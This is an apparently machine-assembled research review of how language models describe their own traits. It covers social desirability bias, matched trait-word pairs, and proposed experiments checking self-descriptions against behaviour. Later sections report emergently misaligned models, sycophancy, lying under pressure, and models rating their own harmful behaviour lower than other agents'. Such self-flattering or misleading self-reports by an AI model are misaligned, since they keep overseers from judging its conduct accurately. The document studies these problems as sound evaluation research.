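Finally, the study measured how models play characters. A model told to be a lazy, irritable person and to make a good impression has to decide how such a person would do that, and its default character may have little influence on its answers. An advantage of the personas, though, is that they include people with poor traits, who have plenty of room to look better. A chatbot answering as itself may already describe itself flatteringly when told to be honest, and then the good-impression instruction would change little even on an easily faked test. Salecha and colleagues found that models moved towards desirable answers without being told to, and the difference between two instructions can't capture a bias present under both.

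### Whether models notice differences that people miss

A language model can rate two statements differently on desirability when people rate them the same. The model might have learned from its training data which of two compliments employers or users prefer, even if the preference is too slight for most people to notice. Pairs matched on human ratings would then control for desirability less well for the model than for people.

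Models rate desirability very consistently. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the questionnaire statements repeatedly, agreement between single sets of ratings from the same model was 0.975 for GPT-5 and 0.980 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 is perfect. Leistner and colleagues needed about 15 people per word to reach similar reliability. A model could therefore respond consistently to a difference in desirability that people's disagreements would obscure.

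Okada and colleagues partly avoided this problem by matching the statements on desirability ratings from two of the nine models they tested. The pairs may therefore have been better matched for those two models than for the others. The rating scale also had a maximum, so the ratings could hide a preference between two statements that were both rated at the top.

Studies of cheating in recruitment, prompted by the concern that applicants will have a chatbot answer their personality test, provide some indirect evidence. *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper on two personality tests, one fairly easy for people to fake and one harder. Most of the chatbots matched or beat students on the easier test but had more difficulty with the harder one.

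GPT-4 did best on both tests. It faked better than 99.6% of students on the easy test and 91.8% on the hard one. If the students' scores followed a normal distribution, GPT-4 was about 2.7 standard deviations above the average student on the easy test and roughly half that, 1.4, on the hard one.

GPT-4 may have found better answers that the students missed, and it may also have faked more thoroughly. People told to fake rarely go as far as they could, as the experts' scores in Wetzel and colleagues' study showed. A chatbot doesn't get bored, and it may not share students' reluctance to give implausibly perfect answers.

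Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, got a less dramatic result. In each of two experiments, they compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT on traits relevant to a job. Without coaching, ChatGPT didn't consistently outperform the adults. This may be partly because the comparison group was working adults rather than students, and working adults probably have more experience applying for jobs.

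The researchers also tried to detect faking with an impression management scale and an overclaiming questionnaire, which asks respondents how familiar they are with various things, some of them invented. Coaching hardly lowered the impression management scores of people or ChatGPT, but it made ChatGPT overclaim less. Instructions can therefore change a model's score on a detection scale, which matters to testers who rely on one to find flattering answers.

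None of this shows that models respond to differences in desirability that people miss. The best test would repeat what Corah and colleagues did with Edwards's pairs. A tester could ask people and several models which statement in each matched pair makes the better impression, then check whether the models choose that statement more often when they try to look good. If the models agree on the better statement in pairs that divide people evenly, those pairs aren't matched for models.

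Okada and colleagues' study seems to be the only published one that compares models' honest and good-impression answers on closely matched pairs. All nine of its models date from 2025, and newer models may be better at finding the more flattering option.

### Adapting the method to trait words

Single words are already in use in human forced-choice tests. Bunji, Okada and Sugiyama (2025), in *An investigation of the item length in the forced-choice psychological measurement*, illustrate the format with a question that asks which of "depressed", "active", "rational" and "honest" describes the respondent best. A tester could adapt the design of the Okada study to trait words as follows:

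- Choose 60 words and make 30 matched pairs, such as "patient" and "creative", using desirability ratings for both an adult and an AI assistant. Then pair the same 60 words again at random. Only the pairing differs between the two sets, so comparing them shows what matching adds.
- Use three instructions: choose the word that honestly describes how you respond, choose the word that gives the best impression of you, and the wording of the original trait-choice test.
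- Show every pair in both orders, in a new conversation each time.
- Have the model name its choice, which avoids the errors of a judge. The tester can repeat some of the trials with the original procedure, in which the model acts out the trait and a judge identifies it.
- Count refusals and report them. Li and colleagues repeated their prompts until they got a valid ranking, and acknowledge that this may have made the answers less authentic. Refusals are most likely when both words are insults.

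Running 50 trials for each combination of pair, instruction and order requires 18,000 short answers per model, fewer than the 25,000 judgments that Maiya and colleagues collected.

For each pair, let A be the word that more people preferred when they saw the two side by side, even if the margin was small. Let *L*₁ be the log-odds that the model chooses A when A comes first, and *L*₂ the log-odds when A comes second. Then:

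*L* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂) / 2

*b* = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / 2

Here *L* is the model's preference for A with the effect of order removed, and *b* is its preference for whichever word comes first. The statistic of interest is the shift between instructions:

*S* = *L*(good impression) − *L*(honest)

Suppose that A is "patient" and B is "creative", and that the model chooses "patient" at these invented rates:

| Instruction | "Patient" first | "Patient" second | *L* | *b* |
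|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Good impression | 80% | 62% | 0.94 | 0.45 |

The shift is 0.51, which means that trying to make a good impression multiplies the odds of choosing "patient" by about 1.7. With 50 trials per combination, the margin of error for this one pair would be about 0.6, so the tester couldn't be confident that the shift was real. Averaging over 30 pairs would reduce the margin to about 0.11 if trial-to-trial chance were the only source of error. It will be larger in practice because pairs differ. (If a model always chooses the same word, the log-odds are infinite. Adding half a choice to the count for each word avoids this.)

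The main result to report is the average *S* for the matched pairs and for the random pairs, each with a 95% confidence interval. Dividing each average by the standard deviation of *S* across pairs gives an effect size similar to Okada and colleagues', with pairs in place of personas. The tester should also report the correlation between *L* under the honest instruction and *L* under the good-impression instruction across the matched pairs, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average but would lower this correlation.

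If the average shift is large for random pairs and close to zero for matched ones, and the correlation is high, matching has worked for that model. If the shift is close to zero for both, the tester can't conclude that the model ignores desirability. The model may choose "wise" over "foolish" 99% of the time under every instruction, leaving no room for a shift. Running the same pairs with a few assigned personas, some of them unflattering, would show whether the model's choices between these words can change at all.

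The results under the original wording can also be compared with those under the two instructions. Suppose the average *L* on the random pairs is 1.0 under the honest instruction, 1.8 under the original wording and 2.0 under the good-impression instruction. The original wording would then be four-fifths of the way from the model's honest answers to its most flattering ones. For "would most like to adopt", this might only reflect the model's aspirations. For "feels most like you", it would suggest that the ordinary test already produces most of the self-presentation the model is capable of.

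## Checking trait choices against behaviour and known training

Researchers who train a model themselves know which traits to expect from it, so they can check whether its trait choices change in the expected direction and whether its behaviour changes to match.

### Choices before and after character training

Maiya and colleagues ran their trait-choice test on three small models before and after training them on eleven personas. After training, the models chose traits that fitted the new persona more often and traits that opposed it less often. The persona statements described only the wanted behaviour, so the models must have generalised from it to reject the opposite.

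The test also distinguished similar personas. The "loving" and "flourishing" personas both made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to choose negative traits such as "arrogant". But "flourishing" moved it more towards ethical traits and away from sycophantic ones, while "loving" made it more contemplative and gentle. The malicious persona reversed the general pattern, making Llama more argumentative and less remorseful.

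The models' ordinary replies changed too. The researchers trained a classifier to guess a model's persona from its replies to everyday messages that mentioned no trait words. In one test, the original model wrote a first reply and the character-trained model continued after the user asked for more. The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models, where 1 is perfect. The malicious Llama also gave more false answers, in line with its persona statements. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 45.9% to 34.1%.

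A fixed preference for desirable words can't explain why training the same model on different personas moved its choices in different directions. It also doesn't explain why the untrained Gemma model ranked "anxious" first under one instruction. Gemma also favoured "excitable" and "enthusiastic", so it may have had an emotional writing style that the judge recognised.

Desirability could still explain part of what changed, such as the closer agreement between the three models' rankings after "loving" training.

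### When subtraction removes desirability

In the earlier choice model, a word's score in log-odds is its disposition part *c* plus its desirability *D* multiplied by the weight *w*. If 0 marks the scores before training and 1 the scores after it, the change for word A is:

*R*₁(A) − *R*₀(A) = [*c*₁(A) − *c*₀(A)] + (*w*₁ − *w*₀)*D*(A)

People's rating of the word is the same before and after training. If the strength of the model's preference for good words (the weight) also stays the same, the last term is zero and only the change in disposition is left, however strong that preference is.

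If training changes how much weight a model gives to desirability, as training on malice might, every trait word's score shifts in proportion to its desirability, including words for faults the model wasn't trained to have.

A tester can check whether only the weight given to desirability changed by plotting each word's change in score against its desirability. If so, the words fall on a straight line with a slope of *w*₁ − *w*₀. Elo scores are relative, so the whole line may sit higher or lower. A trait that the training taught should lie away from the line.

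The malicious persona provides a good candidate, because its statements describe an influence that "appears calm, rational, and conversationally coherent". "Calm" is a compliment, so a general preference for bad words should lower its score, while the training should raise it. In this example with four words and invented numbers, the weight falls from 1.0 to −0.5 and the training adds 2.0 to the disposition for "calm":

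| Word | Desirability | Score before | Score after | Change | Change due to the weight | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wise | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| calm | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2.0 |
| argumentative | −1 | −1.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| foolish | −2 | −2.5 | 0.5 | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0 |

The training taught the model to be calm, yet "calm" was the word whose score changed least. Someone who looked only at the score changes would wrongly conclude that the training mainly made the model foolish.

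The tester should fit the line only to words that the training didn't target, and choose those words before seeing the results. Fitting it to all four words here would give a slope of −1.3 instead of −1.5 and shrink the distance for "calm" from 2.0 to 1.3. Small distances are also weak evidence, because with about 350 comparisons per word before training and 350 after, the margin of error for a word's change is at least 0.3, or about 50 Elo points.

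Nobody seems to have published such a plot, but one reported result makes it worth drawing. Llama became more willing to be "argumentative", even though the malicious persona's statements call for friendly engagement and almost no open hostility. A general shift towards undesirable trait names would explain this at least as well as the persona does.

The plot can't always separate real change from a change in *w*. If a model has become worse in every way, its dispositions will also follow the line, so the slope will reflect both changes, much as *k* and *w* were mixed before. Narrower personas, such as the poetic and mathematical ones, mostly avoid this problem because they aren't especially good or bad overall.

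### Models that describe bad training

Character training like Maiya and colleagues' includes a stage in which the model writes about itself, so the model may learn only the right words. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility in *Tell me about yourself* by training models on examples of a behaviour without ever training them to describe it.

Models in two papers could describe behaviour they had learned. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that had learned to make risky decisions answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about their predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a less flattering example: a model that had learned from insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". A model that always picked the better-sounding description of itself wouldn't say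 this.

A model could still give an unflattering answer because it has shifted towards describing itself negatively in general. Plunkett and colleagues' follow-up, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness* also covers, is harder to explain that way. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Random weights aren't consistently flattering or unflattering, so the models can't have found the right answers by judging desirability.

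Another follow-up, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), found that a very small adjustment to a model's parameters was enough to produce this kind of self-description. The internal representations were specific to each kind of behaviour, which is also evidence against the self-descriptions coming from a single general sense of being bad.

The closest test of the choice between "honest" and "manipulative" is in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026). The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 false answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then retrained each model on correct answers or secure code. The first kind of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations,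 an effect called emergent misalignment.

At each stage, the models described themselves using six pairs of opposites. Two of these were "good" and "evil", and "trusted" and "feared". The other four paired "honest", "helpful", "harmless" and "aligned" with their direct opposites. The models answered in four ways:

- choosing one of the two words
- rating a statement about themselves
- giving a number from 0 to 10
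- answering in French or German, depending on which trait applied

The researchers averaged the four methods into a score from 0 (the good word) to 1 (the bad word).

To measure behaviour, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, generated ten replies to each prompt and counted only the worst one. GPT-4.1 judged how harmful that reply was. Across the 15 versions of the models, measured harmfulness correlated with self-described harmfulness at 0.79.

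That is far better than most self-reports manage, but the correlation depends heavily on the large contrast between the original models and the badly trained ones. The retrained models are more informative. These are the results for the models trained on trivia, with both measures running from 0 to 1:

| Model | Measure | Original | After false answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
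| GPT-4.1 | Measured harm | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | Self-described harm | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Measured harm | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Self-described harm | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Measured harm | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Self-described harm | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The smallest model's self-descriptions returned most of the way to harmless, but its worst replies stayed nearly as harmful as before. Across the six retrained models, including those trained on code, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.41, which cannot be distinguished from zero with so few models.

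Part of this gap may come from counting only the worst of ten replies. A model that gives harmful replies 20% of the time has an 89% chance of giving at least one in a set of ten, even though "harmless" could be a fair description of its typical reply. Still, anyone relying on the smallest model's self-description would have thought the retraining had worked much better than it had.

The six pairs also seem to be an example of the problem with malicious training. For the trivia models, all six scores started near the good-word end of the scale (0.00 to 0.13), rose to between 0.52 and 0.79, and then fell back to between 0.09 and 0.21. A model that had started to prefer bad words in general would produce the same pattern.

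The weight on desirability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because "evil", presumably the worst word on the list, gained the least. It reached 0.52 after training, while "unhelpful" reached 0.79 and "dishonest" 0.74. Those two words are closer to what the models had learned, which was to give false answers. The models trained on insecure code had the opposite order, with "evil" highest at 0.45 and "unhelpful" lowest at 0.30, so a general preference for bad words fits them better. Six pairs are too few to be confident about either pattern, and the question about helpfulness asked what the model preferred to be rather than what it was.

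### Self-descriptions and behavioural tasks

Most models haven't had such dramatic training, and their self-descriptions match their behaviour much less well. Han and colleagues compared self-reports with behaviour in four areas:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when most cards win points and a few lose them.
- **Social bias:** it matches names from two social groups with good and bad attributes.
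- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions and says how confident it is, then rates its confidence again on review. The researchers check both ratings against each other and the first against its accuracy.
- **Sycophancy:** it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

For each trait and task, the researchers checked whether the relationship between them had the same direction as in people. The directions matched 45% of the time for neuroticism and 62% for agreeableness, where chance would give 50%. Among individual models, only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, at 82%. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but both results could have been due to chance.

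This standard is demanding, since a model could describe itself accurately even if its traits did not correlate with each other as they do in people. The Big Five are also very broad. Several of the same researchers address this weakness in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), where they note that such traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviours even in people.

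They gave 11 models questions about the exact behaviour in each task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. The questions and the task came either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The correlations between answers and behaviour were:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
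| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and behaviour tests were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted the first three behaviours about as well as intentions predict behaviour in people. The Big Five hardly predicted them. When the questions and tests were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive relationship overall.

The sycophancy result points to a problem with trait-choice tests. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both arrangements, but they behaved differently when the questions were no longer in the context. Answering the questions had apparently influenced their behaviour. A trait-choice test also puts the choice and the reply in one conversation, so an "ethical" reply may show only that the model can follow its choice within that conversation.

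The social bias result is odder because models that gave the more desirable answer behaved worse. Those that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations, even in a separate conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues compare them to people who try too hard to suppress a bias.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of statements about themselves with their responses to realistic situations. For several traits, higher self-ratings within a single model went with less of the behaviour. Contreras found a similar negative relationship for caution when comparing different models.

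Even when a model's answers about itself are accurate, they may not be about that model in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected or lying under pressure. They used nine evaluations and 12 model entries (three models appear twice, with and without extra reasoning). They then asked the models to predict how their behaviour would vary from one situation to another.

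| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model says how often it would do something | 0.04 |
| The model says how often capable AI agents in general would | 0.16 |
| The model chooses which of two situations would make it do so more | 0.22 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The forced choice predicted behaviour better than the direct question, partly because it didn't require a model to admit how often it would misbehave. In one evaluation of misuse under pressure, models mostly denied that they would do anything wrong. The correlation with their behaviour was zero for direct answers, 0.21 for the forced choice, and 0.26 for questions about AI agents in general.

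A model may also choose "honest" because it has learned that AI assistants are usually honest. The same study also found a clear bias in models' favour: they gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, which sometimes improved specific predictions. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

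Trait words themselves have had less testing. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models place themselves between the words in 464 opposing pairs. They contrast the models' ratings of themselves as precise, kind and obedient with known failures such as invented facts, flattery and agents that break instructions. But they didn't measure how often the same models failed, and a model can occasionally invent facts and still be more precise than imprecise.

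Flattering trait names can also be accurate. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) examined how two open models behave by default when they act as clinicians. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which of 17 traits were desirable, and the judgments matched the models' default behaviour on 16 of them. The defaults included empathy and trustworthiness but not excessive validation. With models like these, a tester can't tell whether a trait name was chosen because it is accurate or because it is flattering, so a useful test also needs models that behave less desirably.

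### A study that could separate words from conduct

Risk-taking would be a good behaviour to start with because it is easy to train and measure. Peabody also lists a favourable and an unfavourable word for each side, with "bold" and "rash" for taking risks and "cautious" and "timid" for avoiding them. "Bold" and "cautious" are closely matched in Anderson's ratings.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) have already done much of the training work in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote first-person statements describing a specific degree of risk aversion, and trained four models on open-ended decisions such as how to allocate a budget. They held out multiple-choice gambles with numerical probabilities as a test. When they also changed the test's format, the best trained version of each of their two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with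 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original test format.

Their training isn't quite suitable for checking trait choices, because the statements include "I am risk-averse, not timid", which teaches the model a flattering name for its behaviour. A study of trait choices would need to keep such words out:

1. Make 30 copies of one model and train them on examples of decisions, ranging from very risky in some copies to very safe in others. Leave out all trait words and self-descriptions.
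2. Train five more copies only on flattering descriptions of themselves as careful with other people's money, with no examples of decisions.
3. Give every copy the same new requests for financial advice, in conversations that mention no traits. Have people judge how much of the user's money each reply would put at risk, without seeing the trait names or knowing which copy wrote it.
4. In separate conversations, have each copy choose between "bold" and "cautious", between unmatched words such as "rash" and "cautious", and between plain descriptions of the two ways of giving advice. Include unrelated pairs such as "wise" and "foolish" to see whether the training changed the weight on desirability.
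5. Ask each copy which option best describes AI assistants in general, and check whether its answer about itself predicts the judges' scores any better.

The matched pair matters because the other pairs could hide even opposite training. Suppose that one copy leans towards risk by 1 in log-odds and another leans away from it by 1, and that replacing a blaming word with a praising one adds 2 for both. They would choose the risk-taking word this often:

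| Pair | Copy trained to take risks | Copy trained to avoid risks |
|---|---|---|
| bold or cautious | 73% | 27% |
| bold or timid | 95% | 73% |
| rash or cautious | 27% | 5% |

Both copies usually call themselves bold when the alternative is "timid", and cautious when the alternative is "rash". Their usual answers differ only on the matched pair. The unmatched pairs show the same difference in log-odds between the copies, but a tester who looked only at which word each copy usually chose would miss it.

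If choices between "bold" and "cautious" and choices between the plain descriptions both follow the judges' scores, the trait choice reflects conduct. If only the choices in unmatched pairs change, the training has probably changed how much desirability affects them. The five copies with flattering self-descriptions directly test whether trait choices can be falsely reassuring. If these copies choose "cautious" more often but give advice that is just as risky as before, a developer could improve a model's trait choices without making its advice any safer.

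With 30 copies, an observed correlation of 0.50 between choices and conduct would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73, so the test could distinguish a moderate relationship from none but not measure its strength precisely. The researchers could also repeat the test with instructions that oppose the training. *More Than Just Style* (2026), which uses a similar comparison, recommends looking at the size of an effect as well as its direction, because a trained tendency can become much weaker without reversing.

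The same design would work for honesty. Some copies could learn to mention the facts that might change a user's mind about a recommendation, and others to omit them. The judges would need a list of those facts for each request, since an omission is hard to notice from the reply alone.

Most models already behave fairly honestly, so training them to be more honest may have little visible effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) dealt with this by adding an arbitrary preference to its character training, for six cheeses common in America over six European ones. A study of honesty could include a similar preference to check that the training had worked, and rely mainly on the copies that had learned to leave facts out.
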